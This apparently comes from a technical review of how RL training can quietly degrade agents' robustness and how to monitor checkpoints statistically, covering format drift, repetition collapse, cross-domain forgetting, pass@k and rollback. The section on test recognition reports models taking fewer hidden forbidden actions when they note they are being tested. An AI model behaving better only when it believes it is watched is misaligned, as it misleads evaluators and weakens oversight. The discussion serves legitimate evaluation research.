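A fault that the reward doesn't check for can spread for thousands of steps. As a baseline for their own method, Wang, Xu and colleagues (*R2PO*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with ordinary GRPO on grade-school maths problems. The model earned points for marking off its reasoning and its final answer with tags. During training, the tags only had to be present, but the test grader required each tag to appear exactly once.

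Late in training, the model began to split its reasoning into several tagged blocks. The table shows how often this broke the stricter rule on the first 100 test problems:

| Training step | Answers with a format error (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125 |
| 2,000 | 2.75 |
| 2,500 | 6.875 |
| 3,000 | 46.625 |

All of these percentages are multiples of 1/800, so each problem presumably got eight attempts. If so, the number of answers with errors rose from 1 to 373, an increase far too large to be sampling noise.

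The training reward couldn't reveal this fault, because an answer with five blocks earned as much as an answer with one. Wang and colleagues report that reward rose less steeply in this run than with their own method, but not whether it had levelled off by step 2,000. The experiment therefore shows a change that was hidden from the reward, but doesn't establish that the reward had plateaued.

Whether this counts as a loss of robustness depends on how someone uses the model. The arithmetic and final answers in the printed examples are correct, so a reader would see no problem. Software that expects a single block would reject nearly half the answers. The cause is closer to over-optimisation than to a lost skill, because the training reward left out one of the test's rules.

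In a follow-up experiment, Wang and colleagues added the redundant tags to successful answers for 10 steps, starting at step 2,000, and watched the next 100 steps. The GRPO model's error rate rose from 0.125% to 0.875%, while the error rate of their own method stayed at zero. This result is harder to interpret because the main table gives an error rate of 2.75% for GRPO at step 2,000, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

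### Collapse into repetition

Multi-turn agents can fail more visibly. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models for 100 to 200 rounds on four tasks. In Bandit, the agent chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. In Sokoban it pushes boxes around a grid, in Frozen Lake it crosses slippery ice, and in WebShop it looks for a product that matches a request. They used a model with 3 billion parameters for WebShop and one with half a billion for the other three tasks.

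On Bandit and Sokoban, reward improved at first and then collapsed. Early in training, the Bandit agent reasoned in varied ways about what the options' names suggested, but later it repeated the same phrases almost word for word. Wang and colleagues call this the *Echo Trap*. The agent trains on its own successful answers, so any phrasing that happens to earn reward becomes more common in the next round.

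The most useful early warning sign was the spread of rewards when the agent tried the same starting situation 16 times. With PPO on Frozen Lake, this spread dropped sharply at step 40, while average reward stayed close to its best until it collapsed at step 90. On Bandit, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, and reward didn't peak until step 120. On Sokoban, both fell together around step 10, so the spread gave no early warning.

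The 50 steps on Frozen Lake are the closest these runs come to a hidden change during a plateau. But Wang and colleagues didn't test the agents under changed conditions during those steps, so we can't tell whether robustness had already fallen.

A smaller spread isn't necessarily bad, because it also shrinks when an agent gets good. If success earns 1 and failure 0, an agent with success rate $p$ has a standard deviation of

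$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

This is 0.50 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 0.22 for one that succeeds either 95% or 5% of the time.

The other signals were less helpful as early warnings. The gradient norm jumped suddenly at step 90 on Frozen Lake, just as reward collapsed, and at step 170 on Bandit, well after the peak. In the GRPO runs on Bandit and Sokoban, the warning sign was policy entropy that rose rapidly or moved erratically instead of declining steadily, as it did in healthy runs.

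The Frozen Lake agent didn't collapse when Wang and colleagues trained it only on the half of the starting situations with the most varied rewards. On WebShop, agents trained with either PPO or GRPO kept improving even without this filter.

### Skills outside the training domain

Before-and-after comparisons show how large a loss can be, but not when it happened. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO in one of four text-based environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop, Sokoban, ALFWorld (household chores) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). Training lasted 150 steps, with three random seeds.

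The table gives success rates for a model that had first learned from example solutions. The trained models' scores are averages over checkpoints from the last part of the run.

| Trained on | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | Sokoban (%) | SciWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
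| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every model improved greatly in its own training environment and got worse in all the others. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second starting model, which had received only a little reinforcement learning on WebShop. Across both experiments, 16 of the 18 scores in unfamiliar environments ended lower than they started.

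Some of these losses are small. The starting scores are all consistent with a single attempt at each of 128 tasks, which would give Sokoban's 14.1% a standard error of about 3 points. A lucky starting score would also make every later score in that column look like a loss. But luck can't explain the largest falls, such as the second model's drop from 34.4% to 15.2% on WebShop after training on ALFWorld.

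The Sokoban agents' reward had not plateaued by step 150 either. When Liu and colleagues trained them for another 150 steps, their improvement on Sokoban grew from about 36 points to about 68. These agents therefore lost skills elsewhere while they were still learning Sokoban.

Liu and colleagues made the training text more varied by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read in half of the episodes. Going by the scores in their table, this raised total success in unfamiliar environments by 6% to 33%, though most of those scores were still below the starting point.

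Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result from a similar experiment in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. Average success in unfamiliar environments rose by 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger. Of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments, 28 went up and 12 went down.

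Both experiments included WebShop and ALFWorld, so we can compare them directly. After training on ALFWorld, Xi and colleagues' larger model improved on WebShop from 28.6% to 34.3%, while both of Liu and colleagues' models got worse. The models, starting points and training settings all differed, so we can't say which difference caused the disagreement. Xi and colleagues' result does show that training on household chores doesn't always make an agent worse at shopping.

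Xi and colleagues also found one very large loss. After the 7-billion-parameter model was trained in a grid world called BabyAI, its success rate on WebShop fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. They suggest that the agent came to rely on the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at every turn, and then chose badly where no list was available. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain the drop, because the smaller model trained on the same task improved on WebShop from 15.3% to 28.4%.

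Agents can also keep an old skill while learning a new one. Xi and colleagues trained a model on TextCraft, a crafting game, after it had finished training on WebShop. Its TextCraft score reached 82.5%, slightly higher than that of a model trained only on TextCraft, while its WebShop score fell from 86.5% to 86.3%.

The code-repair results fit the idea that varied training protects other skills. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B solved 24.3% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. The All Difficulties model solved 18.3% after supervised training on example repairs, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 33.0%. The Easy Only model ended at 17.0%, but it had its own supervised training beforehand, so we don't know how much of its loss came from reinforcement learning.

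### A sound method that fails on harder problems

An agent may use the right method on its training problems and still abandon it when the problems change. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave Qwen2.5-7B a function's code and an output, and asked for two strings of digits that would produce that output. The model trained on 18 functions, and the basic test used 6 new ones. Harder tests required more answers, used longer strings, or used functions that change a string's length.

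A good solver works backwards through the function and finds the digits piece by piece, while a poor one guesses whole strings. There are a million possible six-digit strings, but if the solver can work out each digit separately, it has at most 60 possibilities to check.

On the basic test, the trained model worked backwards in 85% of its answers and was right about 90% of the time. On the three hardest tests, it worked backwards in fewer than half of its answers and often listed guesses instead until it ran out of space. When the functions changed the length of the string, accuracy fell to 6%.

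The collapse Pang and Wang describe is a drop between two tests, not between an earlier and a later checkpoint, so the model may never have been able to solve the hardest problems. The result does show that checking that an agent reasons soundly on familiar tasks doesn't predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones.

As a remedy, they trained a second model on an equal mix of the original problems and problems with exactly one solution. It did about as well as the first model on the basic test, but on the harder tests it worked backwards almost twice as often and was much more accurate. Two models with similar scores under training conditions can therefore differ greatly in robustness, as the simulated robots did.

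### Falling entropy and a ceiling on reward

For a language model, policy entropy refers to the probabilities of the next token. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues found that entropy tends to drop quickly early in training. In runs that did nothing to preserve it, a simple curve described how performance rose as entropy fell:

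$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $R$ is performance on a validation set, $H$ is entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to the run. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches a predicted ceiling of $b-a$.

For example, if $a=0.2$ and $b=0.7$ (invented values), performance is 0.16 when entropy is 1, 0.37 when it is 0.5, and 0.48 when it is 0.1. The ceiling is 0.50, so at an entropy of 0.1 the model can gain only about 0.02 more.

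If the curve holds, a model that reaches a plateau in this way has also lost most of the variety in its answers, which could leave it with few alternatives if conditions change. But the curve relates entropy only to ordinary performance, not to performance after such a change. It also doesn't show that falling entropy causes the plateau, since training could produce both by concentrating probability on answers that already work.

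### Success within several attempts

A more direct way to measure lost variety is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,$$

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@10. Take an invented benchmark in which half the problems are familiar and half are unusual:

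| Checkpoint | Success per attempt, familiar (%) | Success per attempt, unusual (%) | pass@1 (%) | pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 50 | 20 | 35 | 95 |
| Later | 95 | 1 | 48 | 55 |

The later model solves familiar problems more reliably, but it has almost stopped solving the unusual ones. The earlier model could solve nearly all of the unusual problems within ten attempts, while the later model usually fails all ten.

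The loss can also happen while reward stays constant. If success on familiar problems rose only to 69%, pass@1 would be 35% at both checkpoints, but pass@10 would still fall from 95% to 55%. This would be hard to reverse with more training, because at a 1% success rate all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

To estimate pass@k, testers usually make more than $k$ attempts. If $c$ of $n$ attempts are correct, the standard estimate is

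$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is one minus the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With 2 correct answers in 20 attempts, pass@10 is 0.76. Putting the observed 10% success rate into the simpler formula would give 0.65, which is too low on average.

Pass@k shows whether the model can still find a solution when its usual answer fails. Like entropy, it doesn't measure robustness, because the test conditions don't change. At very large $k$, lucky guesses can also raise the score, especially on problems with short numerical answers.

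### Does longer training narrow the model?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test whether RLVR teaches new reasoning. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models generally overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. Over one training run, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell. The researchers concluded that training mostly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find.

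This is evidence that a model can lose variety during training, but its pass@1 was rising at the same time. The evidence from faster walkers has the same limitation, because they lost stability while their reward was still increasing.

*ProRL* (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion. Researchers at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep its range of answers from narrowing, they penalised the model for moving too far from a periodically updated reference copy. The trained model beat the original at many values of $k$ and solved some kinds of problem that the original failed on every attempt.

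The two results conflict less than they seem to. *ProRL* also reports tasks on which pass@k stayed the same or fell, mainly in maths, where the original model was already strong. The largest gains came on tasks where the original model was weak. If a model almost never solves a kind of logic puzzle, training can teach it a lot, and its solutions have little variety to lose.

*ProRL* therefore shows that a long run doesn't have to narrow a model, at least with varied tasks and measures to preserve entropy. Performance was still improving, though, so the result doesn't establish that training after a plateau is harmless. The earlier case in which pass@64 rose with no upward trend in reward is more relevant to that question, although its reward readings were very noisy.

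### The wrong supervised checkpoint

Many language models get supervised training on example solutions before reinforcement learning. In a 2026 experiment, the supervised checkpoint with the best score was the worst starting point for later reinforcement learning. That model was overtrained on examples rather than on reward, so the result is only an analogy for long reinforcement learning, but it shows that a model can become less flexible without any sign of this in its current score.

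Supervised training can also change what a model forgets during later reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues compared models with and without a supervised stage after the same reinforcement learning on Sokoban. Success on WebShop fell by 56% of its starting value without the supervised stage, but by only 11% with it. The supervised examples had included WebShop but not Sokoban, where the pattern reversed. After reinforcement learning on WebShop, success on Sokoban rose by 2% without the supervised stage and fell by 36% with it.

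### When the model recognises a test

All of these measurements assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, which may become a less safe assumption as training continues. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI studied how often models recognise that they are being tested, known as *evaluation awareness*, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run.

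They also found evidence that this awareness changes behaviour. Models were less likely to take hidden, forbidden actions when they wrote in their reasoning that the situation was a test.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of episodes when it thinks the situation is real and in 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured rate of violations is

$$0.98\times10\%+0.02\times1\%=9.8\%.$$

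If it recognises 20.6% of them, the measured rate falls to 8.1%. The later checkpoint looks safer, even though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. The same effect could hide a small real decline.

Written reasoning may also understate how often a model recognises a test, since the model can do so without mentioning it. Perturbation tests are especially vulnerable because a distracting sentence in a maths problem or a tool that fails at a convenient moment can look artificial, and a later checkpoint may be better at noticing. Recognition should bias results most in tests of whether a model follows rules or tries to deceive, where the model can change its behaviour. It helps much less when an agent has lost the ability to solve the problem.

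## How can a training run be monitored so that a decline is caught?

Most of the studies so far looked for a decline only after training had finished. To catch one during a run, an engineer has to show that reward has levelled off, run the same robustness tests on every checkpoint, and use an alarm that accounts for random variation. The example here is the simulated walker from earlier. Its returns have a standard deviation of 800 across episodes, and changes in nominal return of less than 200 points don't matter.

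### Step 1: Decide whether reward has levelled off

A common method is to fit a straight line to recent rewards and check its slope. *UniBYD* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a method for teaching robot hands to handle objects, uses this to decide when to stop training. It fits lines to the average training reward over the last 8, 32 and 64 epochs (rounds of training). From epoch 150 on, training stops once all three slopes are at most 0.0001 per epoch. The longer windows keep a brief pause in rising reward from ending the run.

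The rule has no lower limit on the slope, so a reward that is steadily falling also satisfies it. It also ignores noise. If each epoch's reward varies around the trend with standard deviation $s$, the slope over $W$ epochs has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{12}{W(W^2-1)}}.$$

For 64 epochs, the standard error is about $0.007s$. Even if $s$ is only 0.1, that is seven times the threshold, so chance largely determines when the rule stops the run.

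The reward in *UniBYD* also changes during training. Its weights shift from imitating a person to completing the task, and the criteria for success get stricter. A policy could keep improving while its reward stays flat, because the task is getting harder. Separate evaluation episodes in an unchanged environment are a safer basis for judging a plateau. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers often draw learning curves from training data to avoid running separate evaluations, and that such estimates tend to be optimistic.

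An *equivalence test* can show that return is flat, whereas a slope test can only fail to find a trend. It assumes that return has changed by at least the margin unless the data show otherwise. The standard version is Schuirmann's *two one-sided tests* from 1987, which *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) adapts to comparisons with as few as two to five training runs per method. Let $\Delta$ be the later checkpoint's expected nominal return minus the earlier one's. The engineer concludes that return is flat only if the tests reject both $\Delta\le-200$ and $\Delta\ge200$, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for $\Delta$ lies entirely between −200 and 200.

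For an 80% chance of passing when return really hasn't changed, the number of episodes per checkpoint is about

$$n=(1.645+1.282)^2\,\frac{2(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $\delta$ the margin and $\rho$ the correlation between matched episodes. For the walker this gives 274 episodes without matching and 55 with a correlation of 0.8. If return has really fallen by 100 points, which is still inside the margin, the unmatched figure rises to about 790.

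The engineer then picks a *reference checkpoint* near the start of the apparent plateau and compares each later checkpoint with it. The whole stretch counts as flat only if every comparison passes. The engineer doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because each added comparison makes it harder to establish that the stretch is flat.

Many researchers don't even provide a convincing learning curve. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers on reinforcement learning for cyber-security. Of these, 28 did not show that the policy had converged before training ended, and another 19 showed it only partially.

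### Step 2: Run the same battery on every checkpoint

A *test battery* is a fixed set of robustness tests, which the engineer should write down before the run starts. For the walker, it might have eight tests: three strengths of push, stronger gravity, noisy sensors, delayed actions, a slippery floor, and off-balance starts. The battery should also run ahead of schedule if policy entropy or gradient norm suddenly shifts. With language models, it is worth recording how often their written reasoning mentions being tested.

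At each check, the reference checkpoint and the new one should run on the same list of random seeds, and the next check should use a fresh list. Reusing the reference's old scores would halve the computation, but any luck in those scores would affect every later comparison. If the reference happened to do well, later checkpoints would look worse, and an alarm that adds up evidence would count the same luck each time.

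How often the situation of interest comes up matters far more than the number of episodes. Take the earlier path-following agent, whose recovery rate after a knock fell from 90% to 10%. To detect a change in success rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with a 5% two-sided error rate and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real change), each checkpoint needs about

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

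episodes.

| Episodes with a knock | Success at earlier checkpoint | Success at later checkpoint | Episodes needed per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9991 | About 12,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 113 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.10 | 7 |

The 12,000 figure is approximate because even that many episodes would produce only about 1 failure at the earlier checkpoint and 11 at the later one. The formula isn't accurate for a sample as small as the one in the last row, so the 7 comes from Fisher's exact test. Forcing the agent off its path therefore reduces the number of episodes needed by a factor of more than a thousand. This test doesn't measure how often knocks happen in real use, so the engineer has to estimate that separately.

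### Step 3: Test for a fall

For each test in the battery, subtract the new checkpoint's return from the reference's in every matched pair of episodes. Then divide the average drop by its standard error:

$$z=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average drop, $s_d$ the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ the number of pairs. With 25 pairs and a correlation of 0.8, the walker's standard error is about 100 points, so a drop of 300 gives a $z$ of 3.

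Some tests end only in success or failure. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which compares a faster and a slower way of running the same robot policies, sorts matched trials by whether both ways succeeded, neither did, or only one did. Only the trials with different outcomes affect the comparison. If, in 200 pairs, the reference alone succeeds 36 times and the new checkpoint alone succeeds 6 times, success has fallen by 15 percentage points (30 in 200), with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 21.

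Even if nothing has changed, $z$ will exceed 1.645 in 5% of checks. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses this problem in agents that have finished training by controlling the false-alarm rate with a bootstrap, which resamples data to estimate how often an alarm would go off by chance.

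A *cumulative-sum alarm* is a simple alternative that also picks up small drops if they persist. It works as follows:

1. Before the run, choose the smallest drop worth catching, measured in standard errors, and let $\kappa$ be half of it. Choose an alarm threshold $h$, and set a running total $S$ to zero for each test.
2. At each check, compute $z$ for each test.
3. Replace $S$ with $\max(0,\;S+z-\kappa)$.
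4. If $S$ exceeds $h$ on any test, repeat that test with more episodes and fresh seeds.
5. If the repeat shows no drop, reset $S$ to zero and continue training.
6. If the repeat confirms the drop, check whether nominal return is still within its margin.

Subtracting $\kappa$ at each check pulls the total back towards zero when nothing has changed. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.5, $h$ is 4, and five checks give $z$ values of 0.3, 1.4, 1.8, 0.9 and 2.1. The totals are then 0, 0.9, 2.2, 2.6 and 4.2, so the alarm goes off at the fifth check. No single result would have triggered an alarm on its own, since a separate test at each of 20 checks would need a $z$ of about 2.8 after correction for multiple testing.

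With these settings, false alarms occur about once every 340 checks if the $z$ values are independent and roughly normal. A steady drop of one standard error (100 points for the walker) takes about eight checks to detect, and a drop of two standard errors takes about three checks.

Running eight tests at each check gives eight chances of a false alarm, so one would occur about every 40 checks. Raising $h$ to 6 brings this back to about one in 320 checks, but a drop of one standard error then takes about 12 checks to detect. For separate tests, the simplest correction (Bonferroni's) divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. Eight tests at each of 20 checks make 160 tests, and keeping the same power would take about three times as many episodes.

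Once a repeat has confirmed the drop, the engineer can use the confidence interval for the change in nominal return to tell whether this is a hidden decline, a visible collapse or a trade of robustness for reward. If the interval is too wide to tell, the engineer has to run more nominal episodes.

Monitoring on this scale requires a lot of simulation. Each check takes 400 episodes for the battery and 110 for the nominal comparison, for a total of up to about half a million simulated steps. Twenty checks would add about 17% to a PPO run of 60 million steps, but in a run of one million steps they would take ten times as many steps as training.

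The alarm is also worth testing on a copy of the agent that has been made to collapse on purpose. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) describes a way to cause such a collapse. Its experiments start from 23 good PPO checkpoints and continue training while randomly flipping the sign of the advantage, so some updates favour the worse actions. An engineer can do the same to the copy and see how soon the alarm goes off. This mainly tests the alarm on visible collapse, because the flipped updates usually lower nominal return too.

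### One run says little about the algorithm

An alarm applies only to the training run being monitored, since another run with the same code may behave very differently. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that when training used world models (learned simulators of an environment), performance collapsed in five of eight runs with identical code, even though the validation loss kept improving. The same random seed led to a collapse on one model of graphics card but not on another.

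Eight runs are too few to estimate the risk well, since five collapses in eight runs are compatible with a true collapse rate anywhere from 24% to 91%. Even if none of 5 runs declines, the true rate of decline could be as high as 45% (the 95% upper limit). That limit falls to 14% after 20 runs without a decline and 6% after 50. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least 5 runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

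Seed variation also makes it hard to tell whether a remedy works. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a task with rare rewards, using eight seeds per method. Starting with an easier reward and then switching to the real one raised the average peak success score from 0.215 to 0.389. But it helped in only five of the eight seeds, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.31).

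### Step 4: Choose which checkpoint to keep

By default, many implementations keep the last policy, although nothing guarantees that it is the best one. Here are four invented checkpoints from one walker's plateau:

| Checkpoint | Average nominal return | Lowest of 20 nominal episodes | Average return on the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,900 | 3,600 | 2,900 |
| B | 4,050 | 900 | 2,700 |
| C | 3,950 | 3,300 | 3,200 |
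| D (last) | 4,000 | 1,500 | 2,200 |

Keeping the last checkpoint gives D, while choosing by the best average gives B, by the best minimum gives A, and by the best battery score gives C. The nominal averages are so close that choosing by them is mostly luck, but the checkpoints differ substantially in the other two columns.

*For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-minimum rule in an algorithm called TD7. The algorithm pauses learning for several assessment episodes and replaces the saved checkpoint only if the new policy's lowest return is higher than the checkpoint's. With few episodes, the minimum penalises unstable policies more than the average does. It also saves time, because the assessment can end as soon as one return falls below the checkpoint's lowest return.

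If a walker falls in 10% of episodes, the chance of seeing at least one fall is 41% in five episodes and 88% in 20. Fujimoto and colleagues found that they could use 20 or more episodes without hurting the final policy, but long pauses for evaluation slowed early learning, so they used fewer at the start. A high minimum return under normal conditions still doesn't show how the policy will cope with a push.

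If robustness matters, the battery score is the most relevant of the four. But picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is, as it may have done with the marathon walkers. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the reason for the similar case of choosing between training settings:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_h \bar G_h\big]\ \ge\ \max_h \mathbb{E}\big[\bar G_h\big].$$

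Here $\bar G_h$ is the measured average return with settings $h$. For checkpoints, the inequality means that the expected highest measured average is at least as high as the best checkpoint's true average. If 20 walkers all have a true average of 4,000, the highest measured average will typically be about 4,470 with 10 episodes each and about 4,150 with 100 episodes each.

This bias is another reason to retest the reference checkpoint at each check instead of reusing its old score. In *What Broke & Why*, for example, language-model checkpoints with peak scores on 36 questions scored 7 to 11 points lower when the researchers tested them on 500.

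*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a check for this bias. The check splits the test questions in half, picks a checkpoint using one half, and scores that checkpoint on both halves. If the checkpoint's advantage is consistently larger on the half used for selection, the selection has inflated it.

The final score should therefore come from a second battery that played no part in choosing the checkpoint. This battery should repeat the same tests with new seeds, to remove the luck that may have raised the checkpoint's score during selection. It should also include new kinds of change, because a checkpoint chosen for handling pushes and altered gravity may be fragile to something else. The resulting score is fair to the chosen checkpoint, but a different checkpoint may still have been the better choice.

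For agents that work from a command line, *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) similarly chooses checkpoints on validation tasks and reserves a separate benchmark for the final scores. According to the paper, a method that deteriorates late in training can still be judged by its best earlier checkpoint. The benchmark score then fairly represents the agent the user will get, but it doesn't show the later deterioration, so the full training curve is needed too.

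*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) found that, for language models trained on maths and code, taking the best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed point in training raised the average score by 1.7 to 2.0 points. Some of that gain is probably luck, and some may come from real differences between checkpoints.

### Rules for when to stop

Muratore and colleagues propose a stopping rule based on performance in new conditions, in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They want to know how much return a policy loses compared with the best possible policy across all the simulator settings it might meet:

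$$G(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J(\pi',E_\xi)\big]-\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J(\pi,E_\xi)\big],$$

where $\xi$ is a random choice of settings, such as the robot's mass and friction.

Nobody knows the best possible policy, so a candidate policy's loss relative to it, $G$, has to be estimated. The procedure first trains the candidate on a few random settings, then trains several reference policies on new ones. The candidate's shortfall against these reference policies estimates $G$, and a bootstrap gives an upper confidence limit. If the limit is below a chosen threshold, training stops. Otherwise, the procedure repeats with more settings, for example twice as many.

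The estimate tends to overstate the loss, because a reference policy trained on just the settings used for the comparison has an unfair advantage. The rule directly addresses robustness, but each round requires training several extra policies, and it covers only the kinds of variation that the engineer put into the simulator. It also isn't designed to detect a decline, since a policy whose loss has grown would still pass if that loss is below the threshold.

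*RHYVE* uses a much cheaper measure, a *collapse indicator* that flags a run when

$$\text{best success}\ge\tau_{\text{best}}\quad\text{and}\quad\text{average of last five}\le\tau_{\text{tail}},$$

with thresholds that depend on the task. For example, the arm that trained on the real reward from the start had an average peak of 0.215 but averaged only 0.028 over its last five evaluations. This separates a brief spike from lasting success, but it catches only visible collapse. A lucky peak can also set it off, so the engineer should retest the best checkpoint before concluding that anything has collapsed.

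### Responding to an alarm

**Roll back.** The engineer can restore an earlier checkpoint and continue training from there. The best evidence for this comes from Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019), in *Ctrl-Z*. They alternated 30 training episodes with 20 test episodes, and compared the test returns with those of every earlier checkpoint. For each comparison they calculated the share of episode pairs in which the current policy did better:

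$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big(R^{(i)}_{\text{now}}>R^{(j)}_{\text{earlier}}\big),$$

where $M$ is 20 and each $R$ is the return of one test episode. If the share fell below 0.1 for any earlier checkpoint, they restored the one that beat the current policy most clearly.

Dasagi and colleagues tested rolling back on simulated robots, making the training harder by randomly changing its settings or doubling the learning rate. Rolling back improved DDPG, an older relative of TD3, in five of six tasks, but made little difference to TD3, which is more stable. They measured only ordinary reward. Their results support rolling back after a visible collapse, but nobody seems to have tested whether it restores lost robustness.

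Their threshold is also too strict to catch a mild decline. If the walker's returns are roughly normal, its average has to fall by about 1,450 points before the expected share reaches 0.1. A real drop of 500 points would give a share of about 0.33 and almost never trigger a rollback. The formula also counts ties as losses, so two checkpoints that succeed in every episode would get a share of zero and cause a needless rollback. Counting each tie as half a win would prevent this.

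A rollback should restore the optimiser's internal state, the learning-rate schedule and the step counter along with the policy's weights, as in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The engineer also has to decide whether to keep the data collected since the checkpoint. In *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a robot folding competition, the developer returned to a checkpoint from a few days earlier and trained it on everything collected since. The developer did this four times and found that it reliably freed the policy from local optima, but did not compare it with a run without rollbacks, so the evidence is only anecdotal.

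On a genuine plateau, stopping training and keeping the best earlier checkpoint sacrifices little nominal reward and saves computing time. The training method in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* does this automatically when the best score on its development set has improved by less than a set amount over several evaluations. Stopping can miss later improvements, such as the steadier cart-pole policies that appeared well after the lowest-cost policy.

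If tests with pushes set off the alarm, the engineer can add pushes to training. This deals with the cause more directly, because the agent practises recovering again. Zhao and colleagues' walkers coped better with action noise after training with it, but that experiment compared finished agents and doesn't show how quickly an agent can regain a lost skill. Performance may dip briefly after the training changes, as it did in the stability-gap experiments, so the engineer needs to set a new reference checkpoint and wait before restarting the alarm. Some test conditions should stay out of training so that the battery still measures how the agent copes with unfamiliar ones.

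If the alarm is false, a rollback throws away useful training, stopping gives up any further improvement, and widening the conditions can slow learning or reduce nominal return. As in the entropy example, false alarms can outnumber real ones, but the repeat test removes most of them. Suppose the alarm goes off in 8 runs that decline and 20 that don't. If the repeat test has a 5% error rate and detects 95% of real drops, about 7.6 real alarms and 1 false one remain, so the share of correct alarms rises from 29% to 88%. The engineer should therefore save a checkpoint when the alarm first goes off and let training continue during the repeat test, so that a false alarm wastes only the extra test episodes.
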